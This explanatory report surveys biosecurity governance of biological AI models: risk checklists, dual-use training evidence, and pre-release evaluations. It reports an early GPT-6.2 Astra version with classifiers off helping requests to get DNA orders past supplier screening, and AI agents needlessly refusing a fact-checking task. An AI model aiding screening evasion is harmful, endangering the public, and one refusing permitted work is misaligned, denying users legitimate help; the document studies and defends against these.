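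The Quickscan also fits AI development imperfectly. Its intended users include people in bioinformatics, but most of its questions are written for projects on a particular microorganism. A developer whose model covers thousands of proteins might answer "no" to nearly all of them, and the questions do not cover model weights or what existing models can do. Hanke and colleagues have called for an equivalent "quick scan" for biological AI.

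RAND, a US research organisation, plans something similar, a calculator that would let developers enter a model's characteristics and release plans and receive a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. The calculator is part of RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, a project to keep risk ratings of these tools current. In earlier work with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, RAND assessed 57 leading biological tools and rated 13 "red", for high concern, and 15 "amber", for further assessment case by case.

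RAND states that the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate. This caution is sensible because the score would depend on what developers knew and chose to enter. A developer who did not know that a model had a dangerous use could answer honestly and still get a low score.

### A worked example

Suppose a university group is building a model that predicts how mutations affect a protein's stability. The group wants to design tougher industrial enzymes and plans to publish the preprint, code and weights on the same day. The model's training data come from a large public collection that happens to include proteins from human viruses. The group works through the Quickscan and then the criteria from Hanke and colleagues.

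| Question | The group's answer |
|---|---|
| Who might misuse the model? | Anyone who downloads it, including people who rely on a coding agent to run it. |
| Does it have a capability of concern? | Unknown. It might also predict changes that make a virus more stable outside its host. |
| Does it add to what is already available? | Unknown. It beats open models on enzymes, but nobody has compared them on viral proteins. |
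| Does the release plan increase the risk? | Yes. Other people could fine-tune the weights, and the group could not recall them. |
| Does anyone else need to see it? | Yes. The "unknown" answers call for a talk with the university's biosafety adviser. |

The group decides to evaluate first. After talking to the adviser, it holds back the preprint and weights, and writes down how it will respond to each possible result. It then compares its model with the best open ones, using harmless stand-ins for the proteins of concern. If the model adds nothing of concern, the group will publish as planned. If it performs much better than the others, the group will ask outside reviewers before releasing anything. It could also remove the viral proteins from the training data and retrain, which may take little computing for a small model and might not affect its predictions about enzymes.

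The group would have reached a different decision with different data or aims. It could have released the model straight away if it had used only enzymes from harmless bacteria and the model had merely matched existing tools. If it had set out to predict how a human virus might evade immunity, it should have sought outside review before training began.

Another careful group might still reach a different answer from the same facts. Hanke and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about what someone can "reasonably" anticipate. They recommend at least two independent reviewers for each case and an anonymised register of past decisions. The local adviser may be little help with the model itself, since biosafety officers usually deal with laboratory work. Hanke and colleagues want training materials for these officers too.

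### What courses exist

Few courses seem to be aimed at AI developers, and it is unclear how many people who build biological models have taken one. The most substantial is BlueDot Impact's *Biosecurity*, a free online course that lists computer scientists and AI researchers among its intended students. It takes 30 hours, over either six days or six weeks, and requires no background in biology. Students read and write on their own, then meet in groups of about eight with a biosecurity expert. The readings include a unit on AI and biology, according to *AIxBio safeguards presentation* (EdoArad, 2026), a post sharing a participant's slides.

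BlueDot Impact has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 across all its programmes, including those on AI safety and AI governance. It does not give separate figures for biosecurity or for developers of biological models. Its biosecurity course is also broader than the training described above. It surveys ways to prevent, detect and respond to pandemics, and encourages students to start projects or careers in the field. Only part of the course would be directly relevant to a protein designer who wanted to assess a model before releasing it.

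The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists a self-paced online course on generative AI and biosafety from Tonex, a training company. Its aims include analysing dual-use risks and finding ways to reduce them. The listing gives no enrolment figures. BlueDot Impact's *AI x Bio Hackathon*, a shorter event organised with Apart Research and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, welcomed machine-learning specialists without biosecurity experience and directed them to the course for background. Participants came to build defensive tools rather than to examine their own models.

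Synthetic biology offers training on a larger scale. The iGEM competition, in which student teams engineer organisms, trains 6,000 students a year to consider the social context of their projects, Sam Weiss Evans wrote in *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022). Medical AI developers may be closer to the position of biological AI developers. In *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, a focus-group study from January 2026, participants said they learned about ethics from papers, seminars and reviewers' comments. One had received so little training that they sometimes didn't know what the problems were. The discussions covered topics such as bias, so they offer only indirect evidence about biosecurity.

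In a response to Urbina and colleagues, Evans agreed that students should learn to think about security from high school onwards. But Evans doubted that better education would be enough, because most researchers have no incentive to spend time on such questions and institutions reward them for output. Even a trained developer has to find time for an assessment, and may have to delay a paper to do it.

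## Does dual-use training change what researchers do?

A course on dual use might teach a protein designer that other people could misuse a model. The designer might still misjudge which models are worrying, or judge correctly but publish at once because a rival is close behind. The voluntary norms for biological AI depend on researchers acting differently, and neither knowing about a risk nor judging a particular case well guarantees that they will.

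Evaluators often assess training programmes at four levels: whether participants liked the course, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether institutions or society changed as a result. *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* (van den Hoven, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) applies these levels to courses on honest and responsible research. Few studies follow researchers after a course to see how they behave.

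### What scientists know about misuse

*Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) reports an early 2022 survey of life scientists at one US research university. The team contacted 347 people, received 183 responses and analysed 127, after dropping those who had rushed or failed an attention check. All the participants worked in laboratories that directly manipulate DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. To keep the survey short, the team randomly assigned each person one set of questions. Of the 127, 35 answered questions about laboratory accidents, 37 about deliberate misuse of biological material and 33 about releasing information that others could misuse. The other 22 answered different questions.

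Participants reported how often they considered the risk in their own laboratory's work and how often a typical scientist in their field should consider it, in effect setting their own standard.

| Risk | Had formal training on it | Faculty who met their own standard | Non-faculty who met their own standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 70% | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 |
| Deliberate misuse | 13% | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 |
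| Release of dangerous information | 7% | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 |

Among these risks, the release of information is the closest to publishing a model, and training on it was the rarest. The most common answer among non-faculty, who were mostly postdocs and graduate students, was that they never or almost never considered misuse or the release of information.

The survey found a gap in training, but it can't show that training would bring what scientists do closer to what they think they should do. The accident figures give reason to doubt it. Most non-faculty had taken a course on accidents, yet only 4 of 19 thought about accidents as often as they believed a typical scientist should. Most faculty reported no formal training even on accidents, and half of the six who answered met their own standard. These numbers are tiny, and professors differ from postdocs in age and responsibility. The comparison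 therefore doesn't show that courses are useless, only that most junior scientists can take a course and most can still fall short of their own standard.

Many participants may also have had little reason to worry. Almost all worked at the lower biosafety levels, and in 71 of 91 responses they rated their laboratory's potential for harm as small or nil. But people who ignored the invitation were probably less interested in the subject than those who replied, so awareness across the university could be lower than the survey found. A developer who works only on a computer would not have qualified for the survey, and has less reason than a laboratory scientist to have taken even the accident course.

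*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) describes a similar pattern in Switzerland, where the national academy of sciences held discussions with 46 scientists from most of the country's academic life-science institutions. People who worked with dangerous pathogens, and some synthetic biologists, already considered misuse when they designed their research. In other fields, participants thought awareness was low among colleagues, students, biosafety officers and institute managers. Graduate students said their degrees had covered biosafety and scientific integrity but not misuse. These are impressions from people willing to spend time on the subject, not measurements. They still suggest that handling a pathogen prompts people to think about misuse, and most developers of biological AI never handle one.

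### What dual-use courses have taught

Courses can teach students what dual use means. *Education and Security* (Mancini, 2016), a doctoral thesis at the University of Bradford, evaluated teaching about biological weapons and biosecurity in several countries. After seminars at European universities, 88 percent of students picked the right definition of dual use from a list. Mancini tested them only after the seminars, so the score does not measure improvement, but one lecturer said that students had never heard of the concept when they arrived.

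Far fewer applied the idea to themselves. Only 24 percent of the European students answered yes when asked whether some of the science they studied could raise a dual-use issue. Mancini points out that nobody checked the answers against the students' fields, so some of those who said no may have been right. Even so, a developer could pass the same kind of test and still believe that dual use doesn't apply to their own work.

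Another attempt at dual-use training took place within the iGEM competition. *The Dual-Use Education Gap* describes a 2018 survey of 192 respondents from 74 universities in 29 countries, and a workshop that the researchers then designed and tested with iGEM teams. They concluded that universities had failed to build dual-use issues into their teaching. iGEM's *Dual-Use Research Workshops* (2021) advertised a later, two-hour version to teams, in which participants look for risks in two real cases and learn ways to think about dual use in their own projects. That format would suit a small AI group, but the 2018 conclusion is about university teaching and doesn't show whether teams acted differently after the workshop.

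Mancini acknowledged that results on behaviour, and on the risk itself, were still scarce.

### Judging a case

A lecturer whom Mancini interviewed was confident that students could define dual use and retell the example from class, but feared that awareness alone would not be enough if they met a real case. Elsewhere in the course, the lecturer tested students on cases they had never seen, but there were too few dual-use examples to train them that way.

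Students may avoid the harder task if they can. In a neuroscience master's course that Mancini helped to teach, 25 students could write an essay on their country's position on the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, or one analysing a possible misuse and proposing ways to prevent it. Twenty chose the treaties. The five who analysed a misuse scored slightly higher for critical thinking, but because they chose that essay themselves, the difference may not be due to the task.

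Practice probably helps. Earlier reviews summarised by van den Hoven and colleagues found that research-ethics courses worked better when participants practised often, in sessions spread over the course, and that debates, role-play and self-reflection were effective. A course for AI developers could apply these findings by having each group assess several unfamiliar models before its own.

The answers would be hard to mark, however, because even experts can disagree widely about dual-use risk. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students assessed up to four real iGEM projects, using a form based on US government guidance. On two of the projects, the experts' ratings alone covered four of the five points on the risk scale. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology that could be dual-use research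 of concern ranged from 3 to 100 percent.

The organisers had picked borderline projects, which merited a review but did not require one under US policy. Experts would presumably agree more about an obvious case, but many biological AI models are also borderline. Because experts often have no agreed answer in such cases, a course cannot simply teach developers to reproduce it.

The students rated the projects about 0.6 points riskier on average than the experts did, and were just as confident in their ratings. If the experts were closer to the truth, improving people's judgement would sometimes make them less worried. A course that made developers worry about every model would therefore not have taught them to judge well, and could delay a lot of harmless work.

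### Acting differently

There is much more research on courses in research integrity, which cover topics such as honest reporting and fair credit for authors. *Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching* (Crean, Gordijn and Kearns, 2024) reviewed 86 publications and recorded what each claimed such teaching could improve, separating awareness of a problem, reasoning about it, motivation to do the right thing, and action. The table shows how many publications made each claim and, in brackets, how many offered or cited evidence for it.

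| Outcome | Teaching improves it | Teaching does not improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 36 (31) | 2 (2) |
| Reasoning | 11 (11) | 4 (4) |
| Motivation | 6 (4) | 3 (1) |
| Action | 13 (13) | 8 (8) |

These figures count publications, so a weak study counts as much as a strong one. They still show far more agreement about awareness than about action. Crean and colleagues concluded that teaching can reasonably be expected to improve awareness and reasoning. They argued that motivation and action are harder to change because both also depend on things outside the course, such as laboratory culture.

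Much of the evidence about action is also indirect, because most studies ask people how they behave instead of observing them. Of the publications that discussed how to assess a course, 31 mentioned unvalidated questionnaires and only three mentioned observation. People tend to give the answer they think is expected, which is easy to guess at the end of an ethics course. They may also misjudge themselves. Crean and colleagues cite a survey in which 93 percent of participants believed they were honest and trustworthy, while 73 percent of the same people admitted they had recently lied or cheated.

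Stated intentions are even weaker evidence, because a developer who promises after a course to hold back the next preprint has not yet had to do so when a competitor was about to publish.

Randomised trials address a different problem, that people who choose to take a course may already be more careful than those who don't. For *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices*, Bruton, Brown and colleagues (2019) recruited 201 American researchers, most of them with federal grants. They randomly assigned 98 to spend three to five minutes writing about how they model integrity in their work and how this fits their core ethical standards. The other 103 wrote about why fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are wrong. Everyone then rated 15 ethically doubtful practices from 1 to 7 for how defensible each was and how willing they would be to engage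 in it.

The exercise made no significant difference. Average willingness was 2.83 in the group that wrote about their own integrity and 2.63 in the comparison group, a small difference in the wrong direction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 points lower to 0.46 points higher, so a useful benefit over the comparison exercise is unlikely. Bruton and colleagues suggested that reflecting on one's own integrity might have encouraged some people to rationalise.

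They also thought the result might help explain why ethics courses often seem to achieve little, but the trial gives little support for this because it tested a few minutes of writing rather than a course. The comparison group had also just thought about research ethics, so both exercises might have had some effect. The trial also measured what people said they would do, so it would be weak evidence about conduct whatever the result. For biological AI, it is mainly useful as a warning against assuming that a short appeal to conscience, such as signing a statement of values, will make a developer more careful.

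Meta-analyses disagree about how well ethics courses work. Across 66 studies with about 10,000 participants, courses for scientists brought sizeable benefits, and recent courses did better than older ones. *A meta analytic investigation of business ethics instruction*, which may be a closer guide to training company staff, found that 25 programmes had minimal impact on perceptions, behaviour or awareness. *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017) reported more promising results for focused workshops for professionals, but also found serious problems with how studies measured success.

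Some of the disagreement may come from combining different kinds of success. *Effective strategies for research integrity training* drew 75 effect sizes (results converted to a common scale) from 30 studies of courses for researchers, and concluded that different learning outcomes should be studied separately. Otherwise, a large gain in knowledge could hide the fact that conduct didn't change.

Surveys comparing trained and untrained researchers are also inconclusive. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, a study from Ethiopia, found no statistically significant link between earlier ethics training and misconduct, but noted that other studies had found one.

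Teaching can sometimes change behaviour. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* cites two randomised trials by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the second a direct replication of the first, in which classes on the ethics of eating animals led students to eat less meat at a local restaurant. The trials are valuable because they looked at what students ate, not just at their opinions. But a student can easily choose a different lunch alone, while a developer who delays a model may lose priority for a discovery and needs the agreement of co-authors who might not have taken the course.

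### Ignorance or incentives

Some sociologists think education campaigns misunderstand the problem. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) argued that dual-use education places too much responsibility on scientists, neglects the institutions and politics around them, and portrays them as "naive dupes" who hand dangerous knowledge to outsiders. They cited interviews in which British scientists were much more willing to give their time to biosecurity if they were treated as guardians. They also thought a course cannot teach people to sort research neatly into safe and dangerous, because the danger depends on who uses the work and with what skills and organisation.

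The survey by Greene and colleagues suggests that ignorance is only part of the problem. Of those asked, 82 percent at least slightly agreed that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider deliberate misuse, and 93 percent said the same about releasing information, so most did not need a course to teach them that they had these responsibilities. But most thought that career pressures discouraged scientists from considering risks, and only seven participants thought they encouraged it.

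Participants also expected the burden of dealing with information risks to grow as a project went on, rating it on a five-point scale at 2.39 during design, 2.64 during data collection and 3.29 during writing and publication. A request to delay a preprint therefore comes when scientists find it hardest to comply. If training affects conduct at all, a course at the start of a project is more likely to do so.

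A few of the Swiss scientists made a similar objection. They told Oeschger and Jenal that education would not go far enough, because competition and the way institutions evaluate research discourage people from volunteering information about risks. They wanted funders to reward people who volunteered it. Most participants preferred education to a code of conduct, and the academy, which had set out to write a code, published a brochure instead.

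Incentives cannot make people weigh a risk that has never occurred to them. The team at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, for instance, had never thought about misuse. A developer in that position would not respond to a reward for reporting misuse risks, having none to report. Marris and colleagues themselves considered education worthwhile as part of a larger strategy.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different people. Training is most likely to help developers who would willingly test a model but have never thought to, and less likely to help those who already know the risk and cannot accept the delay. Nobody knows how many developers of biological AI are in each group, which is a good reason to offer training but not to rely on it.

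### A trial with AI developers

None of the studies above was designed to test people who build biological AI models. A trial with these developers could be more informative than most of the research on ethics courses, because much of their conduct leaves a public record. Preprint servers and code repositories record posting dates, so a researcher can see when a group released its weights. If groups also deposited a dated copy of any evaluation before release, the researcher could check whether the evaluation came first.

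The trial would randomly assign whole research groups, since colleagues talk to each other and usually decide together when to publish. Half would take a dual-use course at the start of a project. The other half would take an unrelated course of the same length, perhaps on documenting software, and could take the dual-use course later. Assessors who did not know which course a group had taken would follow every project to publication.

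Assessors would measure knowledge, judgement and conduct separately. They would test knowledge with a short test. To test judgement, they would ask developers to assess unfamiliar models, including some that an expert panel had agreed were clearly harmless or clearly worrying. For conduct, they would record whether the group had made a dual-use assessment before release, sought outside advice when the answers were unclear, and waited for any test results. They would also count the harmless models that groups delayed for no good reason.

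Such a trial would need many groups. Suppose one untrained group in ten assesses its model before release, and the course raises this to one in four. The trial would need about 100 trained groups and 100 untrained ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. It would need far more if it counted only decisions to withhold a dangerous model, because few projects would face that choice.

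The same 200 groups could help settle the argument about incentives. The organisers could offer half the groups in each arm a paid specialist to carry out the evaluation, so that groups had training, help, both or neither. If training alone made little difference but paid help led many more groups to test before release, the main obstacle would be the cost of testing, and money for courses would do more good if spent on evaluations.

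## What can a pre-release evaluation show?

Funding evaluations helps only if the results can inform the decision to release a model. A pre-release evaluation tests a model for capabilities of concern, or tests the strength of its safeguards, before public release. These evaluations include several kinds of study, and results from one kind cannot be used to answer the questions another was designed for.

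The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, convenes evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States to make their results easier to compare. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of study.

| Study | What evaluators do | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
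| Capability evaluation | Score the model on set tasks | An estimate of what the model can do | Whether anyone could turn that ability into harm |
| Safeguard evaluation | Try to get harmful help despite the controls | How well the controls work in the version tested | Whether the underlying model has the ability |
| Uplift study | Compare people working with and without the AI | How much the AI helps those people with those tasks | Whether it would help other people or with other tasks |

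None of these directly measures biological risk. To draw a conclusion about risk, an evaluator also needs a threat model, which sets out who might do harm, in what setting and by what steps. The evaluator then needs evidence that the AI would remove an obstacle to one of those steps or make the harm worse.

For biological AI models, capability evaluations matter most. Uplift studies fit these models poorly, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024). Studies of chatbots usually compare people who have the chatbot with people who have only the internet, but it is unclear what the comparison group for a protein-design model should use. Safeguard evaluations seldom apply because almost no biological AI models had safeguards to test when the centre wrote in December 2024.

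### From a threat to a decision

The university group in the earlier worked example did not know whether its enzyme model could also predict changes that make a virus more stable outside its host. Its evaluation would start from a specific threat, in which someone downloads the weights and uses them to choose such changes. The group would then ask whether choosing the changes is a real obstacle for that person. If the main difficulty is handling viruses in a laboratory, better predictions may not help them much.

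The most direct test would be to have the model design a hardier virus and then make that virus. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security advises against this kind of test. A chatbot mostly makes existing information easier to reach, but a biological AI model could produce a new hazardous design, and checking that design in a laboratory could create the organism. Even a program that rates designs for danger could help someone search for more dangerous ones.

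Evaluators therefore use safer stand-in tasks that should require the same ability. The enzyme group could test its model against published stability measurements for proteins from viruses that infect only bacteria. This avoids creating a new hazard, but the result is less informative. The model's predictions might be worse for proteins from human viruses, or better if its training data included more of those. Predicting the effect of one mutation is also easier than designing a virus that works, and a prediction that looks good on a computer may fail in the laboratory.

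A stand-in can also understate what a model can do. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write code for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, a routine procedure. Liu and colleagues scored the code in a simulator, then tried one model's code on a real robot with a harmless commercial kit. All three attempts worked, a higher success rate than in the simulator. They suspected that the model had not always checked its work in simulation, whereas in the laboratory a person returned error messages until the code ran. Three attempts are very few, but comparing a stand-in with the real task in this way is the best way to find out how far it can be trusted.

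The group should set its thresholds before it sees any results, because a developer eager to publish can easily find reasons to excuse an awkward score. Suppose the best open model's predictions have a correlation of 0.50 with the measured values, where 1 would be perfect. The group might decide to publish if its own model scores below 0.55, ask for outside review between 0.55 and 0.65, and withhold the weights above that. These numbers are invented, and a real group would have to justify its own. It would also need a rule for scores whose margin of error crosses a threshold.

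Even large companies have set thresholds that outsiders could not interpret. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines an uplift study that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4. Participants with only internet access scored 25 percent, and the threshold for significant additional risk appeared to be five times that score, or 125 percent. Anthropic's report did not give the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether anyone could reach the threshold.

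Evaluators have to try hard to get the model's best performance. NTI says a low score helps to rule out a capability only if the test could have detected it and the testers drew out what the model could do. This matters especially for an open-weight release, since other people will be free to improve the model. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested it both as built and after deliberately maximising its biological capabilities. On four outside tests taken together, gpt-oss performed about as well as OpenAI's closed model o3 and better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). OpenAI gave extra weight to comparisons with existing models because it could do little to fix gpt-oss after release.

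The test should also cover how people will use the model, so the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants evaluators to test it both alone and in combination with other AI systems.

The report then has to describe both the system and the test. NTI lists the model's settings, tools and safeguards, the tasks, the scoring and the baseline for comparison. Lowering a general-purpose model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can change its score, yet evaluators do not always report the setting. In spring 2025 the reports that companies published with new models left out much of this information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three of those reports against STREAM, a reporting standard for such tests. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini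 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

Finally, the developer decides what to do, though the evaluation may not settle the matter. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain biological or similar weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified, even though they found no strong evidence that such models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. A developer of an open-weight biological model might be unable to rely on safeguards in this way, because they are hard to enforce once the weights are public.

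### An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI now regularly gives outsiders access to general-purpose models before release. One of these outsiders, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had access to GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a later assessment. The most recent case, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows what such testing can achieve in three weeks.

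According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the team received access on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, the team delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

The team tested the same underlying model with different safeguards. The versions with full production safeguards showed what an ordinary user would experience. Another version ran without its biological classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests, and so showed whether the model would refuse by itself. A third type, which OpenAI did not release, had no biological safeguards and gave the clearest view of the model's abilities.

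SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with written questions, multi-step computer tasks, refusal tests and questioning by its own virologists. An early version of the model scored about 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored about three points lower, and expert virologists had averaged about 22 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than its predecessor on a test about human pathogens but worse on two other biology tests. SecureBio also had it rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and some of its versions outperformed the originals. Overall, SecureBio found the model highly capable but saw no distinct jump in biological ability.

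The most important finding came from a test that asks a model to help get a DNA order past a supplier's safety screening. With their classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent. In some cases it replaced the hazardous sequence with a harmless one and then helped, but its advice might still have worked for the hazardous one. After the team reported this, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request in the test.

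The update restored a second layer of protection in case someone got around the classifiers or OpenAI turned them off for a trusted customer. Ordinary users would not have received help even without the update, because the versions with production safeguards had blocked all the requests throughout. The update did not remove the underlying ability. The version without safeguards still scored 69.8 percent on the task, close to GPT-6 Astra's 72.8 percent.

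The test came early enough for OpenAI to act on it, but the public did not see the outside assessment until 2 December, 15 days after release. An evaluation can therefore finish in time to help the developer but be published too late for other experts to challenge the decision before release.

### Tests for biological AI models

No comparable routine exists for biological AI models. Most of them also cannot refuse requests, so the finding that led to changes in GPT-6.2 Astra has no equivalent in a protein-design tool. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, which appeared in May 2025, reported no known published third-party biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures.

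Developers can reuse existing performance tests. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gives the example of ESM3, a protein model whose developers used tests from ProteinGym to compare a version trained without potentially worrying viral proteins with one trained with them. The version trained without them was worse at predictions about viral proteins but remained good at other proteins. This approach takes little extra work, since ProteinGym already contains 217 sets of laboratory measurements and developers want to know how well their models perform anyway. It works only when the useful ability and the worrying one are nearly the same. Developers of an enzyme tool, for example, wouldn't routinely measure how well its designs escape DNA screening.

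*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduces BioRiskEval, a more systematic set of tests for three abilities that could help someone engineer a virus.

| Ability | Data | How evaluators score the model |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling viral sequences | About 10.2 million sequences from viruses found in humans | How predictable the model finds each sequence |
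| Predicting the effects of mutations | 156,178 measured mutations from 16 laboratory datasets | How closely its ranking of mutations matches the measurements |
| Predicting virulence | 369 records of how lethal influenza strains were in mice | How closely its predictions match the recorded lethality |

BioRiskEval is safer than asking a model for new pathogens because it relies on measurements that were already public. Wei and colleagues applied it to Evo 2, whose developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Evo 2's poor predictions about human viruses had earlier served as evidence that it contained little information about them. On the mutation test, its average correlation with the laboratory measurements was only 0.034. When the team used a different test method, without further training, the correlation was about 0.16 on a similar set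 of mutations. That is still weak, but the difference shows that a low score can reflect the test method as well as the model.

The tests also gave conflicting results. Further training on influenza sequences made Evo 2 much better at predicting those sequences, but improved its best virulence result by only 5 percent. A developer who relied on the first test to judge virulence prediction would have overestimated the improvement. Wei and colleagues note that they tested only one model, had virulence data only for influenza A, and did not test other worrying abilities, such as predicting which species a virus can infect. They state that their results do not show that Evo 2 poses a real-world threat.

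BioRiskEval directly measured Evo 2, a biological AI model, but only after its release. The results came too late to affect whether anyone downloaded Evo 2, though they could inform work on later models.

Aharony and an unnamed colleague argue in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (2026) that little published work directly measures what these models could contribute to misuse. Catalogues record a model's size, availability and safeguards, but these details may not reveal what the model enables people to do. The essay also raises questions that developers would need to answer before interpreting a test, such as how well a model trained without viral sequences can generalise to viruses.

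Aharony admits that one experiment might refute the apparent gap and gives several reasons not to prioritise this research: general-purpose models may soon replace specialised ones, laboratory work may be the real obstacle, and the research could itself produce hazardous information. The overlap between general-purpose and specialised models already affects how developers design tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life-science model, lists both tests of protein-function predictions and questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Aharony's essay is an informed opinion, not a systematic survey, but the shortage it describes is consistent with BioRiskEval's narrow coverage.

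### What mistakes cost

Any test will sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose that developers test 100 biological AI models, five of which have a capability of concern, and that the test detects 80 percent of those five and correctly clears 90 percent of the other 95. It would detect four of the five and miss one. It would also flag about ten models without the capability, delaying their release unnecessarily.

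Only about 30 percent of the flagged models would be worrying, so a flag should lead to a closer look, not a permanent ban. A clear result would be more informative. It would lower a model's chance of being worrying from one in 20 to about one in 87, which is a large improvement but doesn't guarantee safety.

Developers could catch more of the worrying models by lowering the score at which they raise an alarm. Suppose this raised the share caught to 95 percent, but the test then cleared only 70 percent of the harmless models. Alternatively, experts could first read descriptions of all 100 models and send only the 20 most worrying for testing. The table shows the average results of each approach, assuming that the experts' 20 include all five worrying models.

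| Approach | Worrying models caught | Worrying models missed | Harmless models delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 100 | 4 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Test all 100 with a lower alarm threshold | 4.75 | 0.25 | 28.5 |
| Review on paper, then test 20 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |

Lowering the alarm threshold would cause about 25 more needless delays for each additional worrying model caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the delays last and how much harm the missed model could do. A two-week delay to an enzyme tool is annoying, but an open-weight release cannot be undone. Reviewing models on paper first seems to be the best trade-off, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggests using such reviews to choose which models to test. But if the reviewers overlooked one of the five, it would not be tested.

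These rates are invented. To estimate real ones, evaluators would need models whose abilities they already knew. Pairs like the two versions of ESM3 could help, because a good test should reliably give the version trained on viral data a higher score.

Evaluators can already measure both how often an AI system refuses harmless requests and how often it answers hazardous ones. *BioTIER* describes a separate set of tests with 61 routine research tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard, so a system cannot score well just by refusing everything. Needless refusals already slow researchers down. When the data scientist Stephen Turner asked AI agents to fact-check a draft review of biosecurity tests, nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner finished the job by hand (Turner 2026, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*).

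### Do the scores track real-world risk?

Critics of these evaluations doubt that a high score means much outside the test. Chan and colleagues describe several ways a high score could mislead. The model may have seen the questions, or similar ones, in training, or its developers may have optimised it for the test. A model that has learned little biology can also solve some tests of sequence models by using crude clues, such as a sequence's length or overall chemical composition. Evaluators should therefore check whether performance collapses when they remove such clues.

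Laboratory work is harder to evaluate. Two early studies of general-purpose models, one by OpenAI with 100 participants and one by RAND, found no statistically significant benefit over using the internet alone for planning biological attacks. Later studies of novices, described above, found much more benefit on computer tasks than in the laboratory. Ho and Berg concluded in June 2025 that a low score on a written test is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous. They added that two of the three most common tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between the best models.

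Studies with people can be ambiguous too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which the AI company Reflection compared its own model, Beam, with a rival, Kimi K3. On one task, participants using Kimi averaged 6.6 and those using Beam averaged 0.4. These scores suggest that Beam adds little to what people can already get, but the study had only 20 participants, its results were not statistically significant, and nobody checked the participants' plans in a laboratory. Reflection sensibly treated the study as one piece of evidence among several.

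Better tests can answer some of these objections. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on both SecureBio's virology test and a version that gives fewer clues to the right answers, so those clues probably explain little of its score. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested how well the same model could predict experimental results, using 21 findings that seven academics had not yet made public. The model is therefore unlikely to have seen the answers. Another company used three harmless organisms to measure how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out by itself.

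An evaluation score does not give the probability of an attack, so experts still have to judge whether an ability would be useful in practice. In the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, for example, the version without safeguards outperformed every earlier model on a task about evading DNA screening, but SecureBio judged that a malicious actor would find the model's approach inconvenient to carry out.

A rough measure may be enough for a release decision. A developer does not need to know the probability of a pandemic to see that a new model is no better than the open ones at a worrying task. The objection is more serious when a high score would keep a useful model from the public. In that case the developer should look for stronger evidence, such as a laboratory test with a harmless microbe, before treating the score as proof of danger.

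### Who runs the test, and who sees the results?

Ho and Berg suggest that companies testing their own models may test too little or underreport what they find, because a worrying result can mean extra safeguards and delay. Academic groups have a similar incentive when a rival is about to publish.

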